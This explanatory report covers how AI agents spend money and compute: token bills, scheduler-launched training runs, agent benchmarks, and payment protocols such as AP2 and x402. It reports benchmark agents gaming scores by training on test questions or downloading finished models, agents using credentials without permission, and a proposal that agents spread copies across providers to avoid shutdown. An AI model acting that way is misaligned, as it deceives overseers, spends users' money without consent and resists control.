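Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source AI agent OpenClaw and joined OpenAI in February 2026, later published a screenshot of his project's spending. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* gives the total as $1,305,088.81 over 30 days, for 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests. Three people ran about 100 Codex agents, and OpenAI paid the bill. Steinberger estimated that the same work would have cost around $300,000 if he hadn't used Codex's fast mode. The rates below are calculated from these totals.

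| | As billed, with fast mode | Estimate without fast mode |
|---|---|---|
| Per agent, 30 days | $13,051 | $3,000 |
| Per agent, per day | $435 | $100 |
| Per person, 30 days | $435,030 | $100,000 |
| Per million tokens | $2.16 | $0.50 |

Steinberger estimates that about $1 million of the bill was for speed rather than additional tokens. Each agent sent a request every 34 seconds on average, day and night, and a request used about 79,000 tokens. Most of these tokens were probably earlier conversation that the agents sent again.

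The agents reviewed proposed code changes, looked for security flaws, merged duplicate bug reports, wrote fixes and watched for drops in performance. These jobs are largely independent of one another, like the parts of the finance task, so they suit many agents. It isn't clear how many of the hundred were sub-agents, since people may have started most of them directly. There is also no measure of what the three developers would have produced with ten agents instead of a hundred. Steinberger describes the spending as research into how software development would change if the cost of tokens didn't matter.

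Most developers spend far less. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI says Codex costs an average of $100 to $200 per developer per month, so even without fast mode, the OpenClaw team's usage would have cost at least 500 times as much per person. List prices can also overstate what a user pays. A $200 monthly Codex subscription includes usage worth $5,000 to $6,000 at list prices, so the project's usage without fast mode would equal that of about 60 subscriptions, which cost $12,000 a month.

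Company spending on AI is similarly uneven. Ramp, which provides corporate credit cards, analyses its clients' transactions. The 1 per cent of clients that spend the most per employee pay an average of about $7,450 per employee per month, while the median client pays $11. Mint reports that total AI spending by Ramp's clients rose 13-fold in a year. It lists agents that build their own agents among the causes of rising costs, along with reasoning models and employers who encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible. Ramp's totals don't separate these causes, so they don't show how much of the growth comes from delegation.

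Companies have begun to save money by using cheaper models. An adviser on cloud costs told Mint that Anthropic's Sonnet in some cases costs a twentieth as much as Opus, and that Moonshot's Kimi can cost a twentieth as much as Sonnet. At those prices, a lead agent could run twenty sub-agents on Sonnet, or four hundred on Kimi, for about the price of one on Opus.

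## How do agents commission training runs and experiments?

Besides starting other agents, an agent can launch a training run that occupies a cluster of GPUs for hours or days. The agent uses tokens only to write the program, start it and read the output.

### One job from start to finish

Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether a small language model would learn faster at a different learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step changes the model. The agent edits a training script and writes a job file that names the script and requests four GPUs for up to twelve hours. It sends the file to the scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run on which machines in the company's shared cluster. With Slurm, a common scheduler, the command is `sbatch train.sh`. Slurm returns a job number and queues the job. It starts the script when four GPUs are free and stops it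 if it is still running after twelve hours.

The script writes its progress to a log file. If it crashes in the first minute, the agent reads the error message, corrects the script and submits it again. If it finishes, the agent compares the result with the previous run, decides what to change and submits the next job.

The script can be short because it mostly repeats the same few lines of code, with a single number setting how many times. Each pass takes a batch of text, has the model predict every token from the ones before it, measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

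When Opus 5.5 tried to train a language model in Singularity-Bench, the new model trained on almost ten thousand times as many tokens as the agent could have written itself. According to Zhou and colleagues, the agent measured how fast the four GPUs could train, chose a model size to suit, and had its main run going after 44 minutes. That run processed 21.6 billion tokens in batches of about a million, so the training loop repeated roughly 21,000 times. At about 570,000 tokens a second, this takes ten and a half hours. The agent's entire model bill for the task, $44.70, would pay for at most 2.2 million written tokens.

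An agent can request 400 GPUs instead of 4 by adding two characters to the job file. On a shared cluster, the scheduler will reject or delay the request if the account's quota is too small, so the quota limits an agent far more than the effort of writing the job does.

An agent can spend more on waiting for a job to finish than on writing the script for it. The agent uses no tokens while it waits if the harness notifies it when the command ends. If the agent checks the log itself, each check is a model call that resends the conversation. With Opus 5.5 and a conversation of 100,000 tokens, one check costs about 2 cents if Anthropic can reuse its earlier computation and 40 cents if it can't. Checking every five minutes for ten hours would therefore cost $2.40 or $48, while writing a script of 5,000 tokens costs 10 cents.

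Agents can also fail at this stage. In the same task, MiniMax M3, a Chinese model running in Codex, wrote a malformed tool call after 53 minutes. Codex treated the call as a final message and ended the session, which stopped the training before the script saved a copy of the model. On a cluster with a scheduler, the job would normally have continued without the agent.

### A hundred experiments in a night

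In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a very small version of this cycle. It needs one GPU and no scheduler. The agent tries to improve a small language model by editing a single file, `train.py`, which contains the model's design and training procedure.

*Autoresearch*, a guide to the code, lists the steps. The agent thinks of a change, such as a depth of 10 layers, edits the file and records the new version with Git, a program that keeps a history of changes. It then runs this command:

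`uv run train.py > run.log 2>&1`

The command trains the model and sends everything the script prints to a file, which keeps the progress reports out of the agent's conversation. The agent then extracts only the model's score from the file. It keeps the change if the score has improved and otherwise uses Git to restore the earlier version. It notes the result in a table and starts again.

The score is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. Because it is measured per byte, not per token, scores stay comparable when the agent changes how the model divides text into tokens.

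Every run lasts exactly five minutes. Garry's List, a website that covered the project, estimates that this allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. According to the guide to the code, a full cycle takes five to seven minutes including start-up, which gives 69 to 96 experiments in an eight-hour night. The fixed time makes the experiments comparable and prevents the agent from raising its score by using more computing. If the agent doubles the size of the model, each training step takes longer, so the model completes fewer steps.

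Each experiment runs for a fixed five minutes, so a hundred use about 8.3 GPU-hours, or $25 at $3 an hour. The cycle repeats until somebody stops it, so the number of experiments and their total cost have no set limit.

The method has some weaknesses as research. An agent that keeps only the changes that help on their own will miss pairs of changes that help only together. Some apparent improvements will be luck, since the agent compares a hundred results on the same test data and keeps the good ones. A setting that works best for five minutes of training may not work best for five days. A person would still have to repeat the promising results at a larger scale, where GPU time is much more expensive.

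### Ten hours on one GPU

In autoresearch, the agent decides what to try but not how long to train. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark by Ben Rank and colleagues, leaves both decisions to the agent. It gives each agent one H100 for ten hours and a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't had the post-training that would make it a useful assistant. The agent has to post-train the model to improve its score on a particular test. It can collect examples, train on them, check the result and try again, and it has to divide the ten hours between short trials and longer runs.

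The protocol uses four base models and seven tests in subjects such as mathematics, programming, science and health. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a later paper that uses the same protocol, counts 28 combinations. At ten hours per combination, a full evaluation of one agent reserves 280 GPU-hours, which would cost about $790 at SemiAnalysis's H100 price for March 2026.

The best agent averaged 23.2 per cent on the tests, while the versions post-trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1 per cent. The comparison favours the developers, who presumably had far more than the agents' ten hours and one GPU. The agents did better when the target was narrow. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on a test of calling software functions correctly, which beat the official version.

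Some agents found ways to score well with very little training. They trained on the test questions or downloaded a model that had already been post-trained. An agent's score on such a task is therefore weak evidence of how it used the GPU unless someone also inspects the run.

Newer models seem to be better at this work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.5 scored 38.8 per cent on PostTrainBench Lite and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Terra, which costs half as much per token as Sol, scored 51.5 per cent. These scores can't be compared directly with the 23.2 per cent, which came from a different version of the test, but the 11.5-point rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol suggests that OpenAI's own models have improved.

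### Six tasks against human-built systems

Singularity-Bench gives agents more hardware and a wider range of work. Three of its six tasks involve training a model. The other three involve building an engine that serves a model to users, a coding harness, and a system that runs 28 models on a shared cluster. The agents start from minimal code and have no internet access, so they can't download a finished solution. Zhou and colleagues compare the agents' results with those of established, human-built software or training recipes run on the same hardware.

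| Task | Hardware and time | Human-built reference | Reference's score | Opus 5.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch | 4 GPUs, 12 hours | OLMo 2 recipe | 14.17 (lower is better) | 12.77 |
| Prepare a small model for reinforcement learning | 4 GPUs, 12 hours | PRISM recipe | 0.175 | 0.319 |
| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning | 4 GPUs, 12 hours | Miles | 0.539 | 0.533 |
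| Build a serving engine | 4 GPUs, 12 hours | SGLang | $8.18 | $11.52 |
| Build a coding harness | 1 GPU, 6 hours | Claude Code | 0.438 | 0.468 |
| Run 28 models on a cluster | 16 GPUs, 4 hours | Dynamo | 0.460 | 0.510 |

The first score is perplexity. A perplexity of 12.77 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens.

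Zhou and colleagues divide each of an agent's six scores by the reference's score and average the ratios into an index. They invert the ratio for perplexity and count a failed task as zero. An index of 1 means that an agent matches the human-built systems on average. Opus 5.5's six ratios are about 1.11, 1.82, 0.99, 1.41, 1.07 and 1.11, which average 1.25. The other ten agents average 0.60, ranging from 0.97 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.22 for MiniMax M3 in Codex. Six of the eleven agents scored zero on the serving engine.

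Opus 5.5's result is impressive, but a good part of its 1.25 average comes from one task, preparing a small model for reinforcement learning, and without that task the average is 1.14. Opus 5.5 leads on the coding harness because it fixed one more bug, and its result on the third task is a statistical tie. The main table also uses only one run per agent and task. This matters most for the serving engine, where the same model at other effort settings sometimes scored lower than SGLang.

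The references are also existing products and recipes, not the work of engineers given the same twelve hours and instructions. In the preparation task, every prepared model goes through the same five hours of reinforcement learning before the tests. Opus 5.5 trained its model on complete chains of reasoning in the formats that the graders accept, and made sure it learned to finish within the length limit. Raw web pages and code made up 52.5 per cent of the training text in the PRISM recipe. Engineers who tuned PRISM for this test might well have closed much of the gap.

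### What the agents did with the hardware

Agents with equal GPU-hours can get very different amounts of computation from them. In the task of training a model from scratch, the supplied compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) did not support the GB300. Five agents patched it and sustained 795 to 923 trillion operations a second on each GPU, while the five that trained without compiled code reached 307 to 513.

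As a result, the five best models were each trained with 1.1 to 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and the others with at most 0.67 × 10²⁰. But more computing was not enough by itself. The human-built recipe used about 2.4 × 10²⁰, twice as much as Opus 5.5, and produced a worse model. Opus 5.5 trained a smaller model with a different optimiser (the procedure that decides how to adjust the parameters) and scheduled the learning rate to reach zero just before the deadline.

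The preparation task makes it harder to choose between experiments and the main run. It comes with about 700 billion tokens of text, far more than an agent can use in twelve hours, and the agent doesn't know which tests the graders will use. The agent has to run small trials to find a good mixture of text, and each trial takes time from the main run. Three agents trained models that scored between 0.039 and 0.051. The same small model scored 0.095 when it went straight to reinforcement learning, so these agents' training had made it worse. Kimi K3 in Claude Code, for instance, taught its model to imitate long reasoning but not to finish it, and the length limit cut off nearly four fifths of the model's answers in mathematics and programming.

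In the third training task, the job consists largely of inference. The model under training tries to solve programming problems, a program checks each attempt, and the training procedure rewards the ones that pass. The leading runs collected between 4,259 and 8,193 attempts. These run on the allotted GPUs, so the GPU-hours already include them. Seven of the eight agents built on open-weight models (models that anyone can download) achieved no improvement beyond noise. Several submitted a model after one to four updates, and others lost their updates to rounding errors.

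At least in this setting, where agents had a fixed allotment of computing and a deadline, the common failure was to use too little of it. Zhou and colleagues' plot of GPU activity for GPT-6.1 Sol shows that its first two training tasks kept all four GPUs busy most of the time, while the reinforcement learning used them in short bursts and the coding harness barely used its one GPU. In the preparation task, four agents used only 1.7 to 4.2 of their twelve hours, each leaving 31 to 41 GPU-hours unused. Some declared the work finished too early, some misread the clock, and some ended the session while training was still running.

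### When the hardware costs more than the model

The six allotments add up to 262 GPU-hours:

$$4 \times 48 + 6 + 64 = 262$$

Opus 5.5's model calls for the whole benchmark cost $425.41. Since it worked alone, this is its own consumption, I, and the hardware is its commissioned compute, C. The hardware costs more than the model calls if a GPU-hour costs more than

$$\frac{\$425.41}{262} \approx \$1.62$$

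The break-even price is 32 cents for GPT-6.1 Sol, which had a bill of $84.52, and under 2 cents for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex, which had a bill of $4.36.

The market price of a GB300 is almost certainly above all three, since even the older H100 rented for $2.82 an hour. At $3 an hour, the same cautious price as before, the 262 GPU-hours cost $786, and the three agents compare as follows.

| Agent | Index | Own consumption (I) | Directed compute (D) | D / I |
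|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 1.25 | $425.41 | $1,211 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 0.97 | $84.52 | $871 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex | 0.70 | $4.36 | $790 | 181 |

The highest ratio is again due to the model's low cost, not better work. At $6 per GPU-hour, the ratios would be 4.7, 19.6 and 362.

The balance also varies between tasks. These are the figures for Opus 5.5.

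| Task | GPU-hours allotted | Model bill | Break-even price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch | 48 | $44.70 | $0.93 |
| Prepare a small model for reinforcement learning | 48 | $45.44 | $0.95 |
| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning | 48 | $61.51 | $1.28 |
| Build a serving engine | 48 | $140.42 | $2.93 |
| Build a coding harness | 6 | $85.27 | $14.21 |
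| Run 28 models on a cluster | 64 | $48.07 | $0.75 |

In the three training tasks, the hardware costs more than the model calls, even at fairly low rental prices. For the serving engine, the two costs are about equal at a rental price of $3 an hour, because Opus 5.5 spent so much on writing and testing code. For the coding harness, the model calls cost several times as much as the GPU would. An agent that mostly writes software directs little computing beyond what is used to run the agent itself, even if it has a GPU available.

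These sums assume that the agents used all their allotted time. That is the right basis for a bill, because an owner who reserves four chips for twelve hours pays for idle time too, but it overstates the work that the agents ordered. The benchmark took about 350 GPU-hours per agent, 88 more than the allotments. Grading probably accounts for most of the difference. In the preparation task alone, each submission is followed by five hours of reinforcement learning on four GPUs, or 20 GPU-hours. The researchers ordered the grading, so it doesn't count in the agents' C.

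Nvidia donated the hardware and the researchers allotted it, so the ratios show only how much computing an agent can use once someone has given it the machines.

### Inside the AI companies

The benchmark's jobs are small by the standards of a large AI company. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 700,000 GPU-hours on the A100, a chip from 2020, for automated attempts to break the safeguards of GPT-5.6. If a GB300 does the work of ten A100s, that round of testing used about 270 times as much computing as Singularity-Bench allots to one agent. An agent with access to such a company's cluster could, in principle, start much larger jobs with equally short commands.

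When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its employee Tejal Patwardhan announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had "post-trained" Luna, the smallest model in the family. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange that followed. Nikola Jurkovic, who was asking from outside the company, understood that Sol had taken an existing configuration, made small changes to a file that schedules runs, and started a run. He also understood that this happened in a controlled test and played no part in making the Luna that customers use.

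Ted Sanders of OpenAI replied but neither confirmed nor denied these details. He said Sol had not rebuilt the company's systems from scratch, but had done much more than press a button and had completed a task that previously needed skilled employees. Mowshowitz found the achievement impressive but overstated. If Jurkovic's account is right, the episode is a clear case of a small amount of text starting a large system. Most of the skill went into building that system beforehand, and the run would have used most of the computing.

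OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how much their researchers use agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, while the number of tokens its agents used internally had grown about 22-fold. Because a share can't exceed 100 per cent, coding inference must have started at 1 per cent or less. It could have grown from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent, or from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent, but OpenAI doesn't give the actual shares.

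The gap between the two growth rates is also hard to interpret. Newer models may use more computing per token, or the two figures may cover different groups of staff. OpenAI warns that such figures don't measure research progress on their own. The growing share covers what this report calls I and S, the inference of agents and their sub-agents. A training run that an agent launches would count in the rest of the research computing, and so reduce the share of coding inference.

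OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. It counts managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers. Together, agents in the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. Until June, their total running time had been lower than the staff's.

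The same report includes a measure that comes close to tracking commissioned jobs, the number of experiments per active experimenter. It reached a record in August 2026, in a series that began in January 2025. OpenAI connects this with heavier use of Codex but notes that its available computing also grew significantly over the period. The count doesn't show who launched an experiment or how many GPUs it used, so a five-minute test and a run of several weeks may count the same.

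OpenAI also sorted the tokens that its researchers' agents used by type of work. In January, most were used to write code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and monitoring runs, which involves waiting and reading logs, had grown notably. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These findings suggest that agents were increasingly looking after experiments whose purpose people had decided.

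Anthropic measures the division of work more directly, using an index it introduced in September 2026. The index rates its AI research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where AI works without any person in the loop. At AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

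The 26 per cent is a share of research and development work, not of computing. One task that Claude leads might be fixing a broken test, which takes seconds of processor time, and another might be running a week of experiments. The index could therefore rise while the computing that Claude commissions stayed the same, or vice versa.

Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that the company monitored more than a billion agent decisions that month. If the two figures describe the same agents, each made a decision about every 80 seconds. This is a good indication of how busy they were, but the total doesn't distinguish a decision to open a file from a decision to start a training run.

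Another of Anthropic's figures comes closer to measuring the computing that agents commission. Raj reports that in a sample week in July, safety work took up about 6 per cent of the computing used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the computing used for "AI-driven" research and development. To calculate the second percentage, Anthropic must have estimated the total computing used for AI-driven research that week. Neither Raj nor The Business Times gives that total or explains whether it includes the training runs that agents start as well as the agents' own inference.

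OpenAI evidently has detailed records as well. When it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, in August, it reported that the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week, and that increased allocations to other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop. Since OpenAI can break down its GPU time by model, it could presumably also break it down by who submitted the job.

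To do so, it would need to tell agents and people apart. A scheduler normally records each job's GPU-hours and the account that submitted it. If agents have their own accounts, adding up their jobs gives a reasonable measure of C. If an agent submits jobs with a researcher's credentials, the record shows only the researcher's name.

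## How can an agent pay for services and rent computers?

An agent without a company cluster can rent servers or buy model calls from an outside provider. It needs spending authority, but it rarely makes a payment itself. Usually a person has already opened an account with a payment card, and the agent uses a credential for that account. The provider then bills the account holder.

### Six ways to cause a charge

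The most direct way for an agent to pay is with an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify the account to charge. An agent with a key for a model service can buy inference by sending an ordinary web request.

A cloud credential works in much the same way but lets software do more, such as create a server, attach storage or delete a database, within the permissions that the account's administrator has set.

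Some services take payment in advance. A prepaid balance is a fairly firm limit on an agent's spending until somebody turns on automatic top-up, which charges a saved card whenever the balance runs low. If each top-up is $50 and an agent spends $200 a day, the service charges the card four times a day, under a setting the user may have chosen months earlier.

A virtual card is a card number that a bank or card company issues for a particular purpose, often with its own spending limit. The limit works well for fixed-price purchases but less well for cloud computing, because many providers charge after the customer has used the service. If an agent runs up a $500 bill on an account backed by a card with a $100 limit, the issuer declines the charge, but only after the agent has used the computing time.

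The last two forms are newer. A payment mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may buy. A cryptocurrency wallet consists of a public address and a private key, and anyone who holds the key can spend the money. Some companies hold the key for their customers' agents and can refuse to sign a payment.

| Form | Who is identified | Who can refuse | When the charge becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
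| API key | The account holder | The provider | On a usage page, usually within minutes or hours |
| Cloud credential | The account holder, and the user or program that the credential belongs to | The provider | In billing records, often hours later |
| Prepaid balance with top-up | The account holder | The provider, and the card issuer at each top-up | As the balance falls, then on the card at each top-up |
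| Virtual card | The cardholder, to the issuer | The issuer and the seller | When the seller charges the card, which may be after use |
| Payment mandate | The user or the agent's provider, through a signature | The seller and the companies that handle the payment | At approval if the user is present, otherwise in a receipt |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Nobody by name, only an address | The seller, and any company that holds the key | On a public ledger, usually within seconds |

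None of these forms reliably records what a person wanted. A cloud credential that an agent finds in a file works as well as one the user gave it for the job. The provider's records therefore look the same whether the user asked for a server, the agent rented more than the user intended, or the agent used a credential without permission.

### From a command to a running server

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out how fast a large model runs on eight H100s. The agent works in a terminal that is already logged in to the company's account with Amazon's cloud service. It writes this command, with a few more details such as which disk image to start from:

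`aws ec2 run-instances --instance-type p5.48xlarge --count 1`

Amazon checked identity long before this, when somebody opened the account with an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and it doesn't check again who is typing. The first thing that can stop the command is the harness, which may require the user's approval. A company can also require a colleague to approve every new server, but this only works if the agent's credential can't create one without that approval.

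If the harness runs the command, Amazon's software checks whether the credential has permission to create this type of server, and then whether the account's quota allows it. New accounts often have a quota of zero for GPU servers, so the request fails until Amazon approves an increase. The account holder or an agent with the right permissions can ask for one, but Amazon can refuse or ask what the servers are for. Finally, a machine of the right type has to be available.

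If all of this succeeds, Amazon returns an identification number and the server starts within minutes. The agent connects to it, installs the software and runs the test. At $3 per GPU-hour, eight GPUs cost $24 an hour, or $576 a day, and large cloud providers often charge more. Charges continue until somebody shuts the server down. Ending the agent's session or revoking its credential doesn't shut it down, and a budget alert normally only sends a message.

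The agent never sees a checkout page or a card number in this sequence. An agent with a cloud credential doesn't need a payment protocol, so restrictions on payment protocols would not affect it.

### A purchase with signed mandates

A payment protocol is useful when an agent buys from a seller with whom its user has no account. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* starts from the problem that payment systems are designed for a person clicking "buy". When an agent buys something, the seller and the bank can't tell whether the customer agreed to the purchase or the model misunderstood the request.

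AP2 deals with this by having the user sign two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the seller checks it. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and to whom, and the companies that handle the money check it. If the user will be away when the agent buys, both mandates start as "open" sets of limits, and the agent later produces "closed" versions for a specific purchase.

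In the documentation's worked example, the user wants one pair of limited-edition trainers from a named shop for no more than $200. The agent drafts the two open mandates, and a trusted screen shows them to the user, who confirms with something like a fingerprint. The screen must run on ordinary deterministic software, because a language model might misstate what the user is signing. The user can leave after signing. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so another program can't use them, and they expire after an hour.

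The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs an offer at $199. The agent then signs closed mandates, which are tied to that offer because they contain its digital fingerprint. It sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment. The provider checks the price and the shop against the user's limits and issues a payment token for this purchase. The shop then checks the basket against the checkout mandates and asks its payment processor for the money. The processor checks that the token matches the purchase and issues a signed receipt.

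Each of these companies can refuse. The shop or the credential provider can also return an error that requires the user to come back and approve the purchase in person. The receipt goes to the agent, the credential provider and sometimes the card network, so an absent user learns of the charge when one of them forwards the receipt.

An agent could use the same steps to buy prepaid credit from a cloud company that accepted AP2. The steps work less well for a server billed by the hour, because a closed payment mandate needs a definite amount and nobody knows the final bill in advance. A user can allow repeated payments within a total budget, such as $1,000, but then somebody has to keep a running total. AP2 also forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the seller or payment company has rejected the previous attempt. A faulty agent could presumably break that rule if nobody else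 kept track.

AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, does not cover passing a mandate from one agent to another, so a lead agent has no standard way to give a sub-agent $20 of its $200 budget. In Claude Code, by contrast, sub-agents normally get the lead agent's connections to outside services, including any to a cloud account.

AP2 is still at an early stage. Google has given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys, and Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop it. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is absent, is a pre-release version. The documentation is also inconsistent. It defines price limits as whole numbers of cents,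 but one example sets a maximum of 100.50. Software that read this as dollars would allow a hundred times as much spending as software that read it as cents.

In October 2026, shops, banks and card networks still did not routinely tell each other what a consumer had authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing its own framework for sharing this information. PYMNTS expects no single protocol to win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026), so sellers will probably have to support several standards.

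The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI was the first to adopt, is a simpler design for shopping in a chat. The buyer saves a card in ChatGPT and chooses a product. OpenAI's *Key concepts* explains that OpenAI then sends the shop's payment company a one-time request with a maximum amount and an expiry date. The payment company returns a token, which the shop uses to take the payment. The shop remains the seller and can decline any agent or transaction. Payments vendor Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained* reports that OpenAI retired ChatGPT's Instant Checkout feature in March 2026, after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had used it, but that work on the protocol continued. Little of this applies to renting computers, because the design assumes a shop and a buyer who picks a product.

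### Payment inside a web request

An agent might want to pay a stranger a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model, but card fees are too high for such small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard American rate of 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents for online card payments, so the fee on a one-cent purchase would be about thirty times the price. Model providers avoid this problem by charging once for thousands of calls, but the buyer must have an account.

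x402 removes the need for one. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, released it in May 2025 and named it after status code 402, "Payment Required", which web standards had long included but almost nobody used. Polygon's *How it works* sets out the exchange:

1. The agent requests a web address that costs money.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and the forms of payment it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet software signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request with the signature attached.
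4. The server checks the signature, usually through a company called a facilitator, which also submits the transfer to a blockchain.
5. The server returns the answer with a receipt.

The currency is usually USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. Buyers need only a wallet, with "no accounts, credentials, or session tokens to manage", according to developer documentation from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The seller can refuse to serve the agent, and the facilitator can reject an invalid payment, but no bank reviews the purchase. The company that issues USDC can block a wallet's address, even if nobody else controls the wallet.

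Each signature covers a single transfer of a set amount, according to Fireblocks' *x402 concepts*, so a seller can't use it to take more. Signatures don't limit the number of purchases, however. An agent with $100 in its wallet could buy 100,000 answers at a tenth of a cent each. A conference talk, OSS Korea's *x402* (2026), therefore places budgets and expiry dates in a policy layer around the protocol. AP2 can supply such a layer, and its documentation includes a sample purchase that uses mandates for permission and x402 for the transfer.

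A capped payment suits computing best. Coinbase's *How it works* describes an option in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges only for what the buyer used. This would work for a model call of unknown length or an hour on a server, but hardly anyone has used it so far.

### How much agents spend through x402

x402 has strong backing. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that a new foundation with 40 members, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Visa and Mastercard, had taken over the protocol. The headline numbers are large as well. The OSS Korea talk gave 75 million transactions worth $24 million for an undated 30-day period.

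Most of the activity has little real commerce behind it. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined every x402 payment it could identify on Base, the main blockchain for the protocol, from September 2025 to June 2026. It counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each, and then traced who had funded the wallets on each side.

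In 21.2 per cent of the payments, the money provably did not change hands. Most of these came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times and all stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025. Another 63.8 per cent were within groups of linked wallets. One operator put up $10,000 and spread money over 337 wallets, which then made 31.6 million payments to the operator's address. About 98 per cent of what that address received went back to the original funder. Only 15 per cent of the payments reached anyone outside such a group.

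An operator who wants to look busy, perhaps to earn rewards that depend on activity, can generate millions of payments at almost no cost because facilitators pay the blockchain's fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled about $356,000.

The real market is hard to measure. Ling and colleagues could trace $187,861 from apparently independent buyers to services in Coinbase's public catalogue, which is 0.4 per cent of the total value, but they could not rule out that as much as $20.3 million was genuine. The low figure leaves out private services that aren't in the catalogue, and the high one includes payments between linked wallets that may not reflect real customers. The count also depends on lists of known facilitators, because an x402 payment looks like any other authorised USDC transfer on the blockchain, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*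 (2026) explains.

In the Linux Foundation's announcement, an executive of one member organisation claims that agents now "purchase compute" for people and businesses. At $3 an hour per GPU, the whole $187,861 would have paid for about nine GPUs running throughout the 280-day study, and the $20.3 million for about a thousand. The OpenClaw project's Codex usage, billed through an ordinary account, came to seven times the $187,861 in a single month.

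The option of paying up to a ceiling has hardly any market. Ling and colleagues found 259 listings that offered it, but 185 of these came from one address that had never received a payment on Base. The eleven addresses that advertised the option had earned at most $1,041 in total.

### Buying computing without a named account

An agent with its own wallet still needs someone to sell it computing power. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that such sellers already exist. They name two services that accept cryptocurrency for model calls, OpenRouter and AI/ML API. For servers, they mention "emerging cloud services" but don't name one.

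This is weak evidence that an agent could buy computing without a person behind it. A company can take cryptocurrency and still require an account, an email address and a customer who can legally accept its terms. Qu and colleagues cite the two companies' home pages and do not discuss their terms of service, so the list is evidence that the companies accept cryptocurrency, but not that customers can stay anonymous. x402 comes closer to letting an agent buy without a person behind it, since the protocol itself requires no account. But when Ling and colleagues tested the 910 web hosts in Coinbase's catalogue that advertised payment on Base, only 474 still returned a valid payment request, and the catalogue covers data and other services as well as computing.

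Qu and colleagues recognise that even an agent that earned its own money would depend on a particular host or on an account that requires identification, and that the host could shut it down however much money it had. They expect agents to get round this by spreading copies over several providers, but that would require several providers willing to sell to the agents.

An agent could also get a person to rent computers for it. Qu and colleagues mention RentAHuman, a site where agents can hire people for jobs in the physical world. Someone hired there could presumably open a cloud account in their own name and give the agent the credential. The provider would then have a named customer on record, but that person might know very little about what the servers were doing.

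## What happened when agents spent more than their users intended?

Four cases were reported in 2026 in which an agent ran up a bill its user didn't expect. The bills ranged from $1,000 to an estimated $78,000. The evidence is uneven, since one agent left public messages while another is known only from an unconfirmed news article.

### Five servers to scan a hobby network

DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practise the technology behind the internet. On 9 May 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 posted a message where members register. It described itself as a "friendly AI agent" whose user wanted it to join and index the network. Its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to register it. It also mentioned a deadline, because the Amazon cloud key its user had provided would expire the following week. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator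 While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the message. Members told the agent to read the guide and ask its owner for permission.

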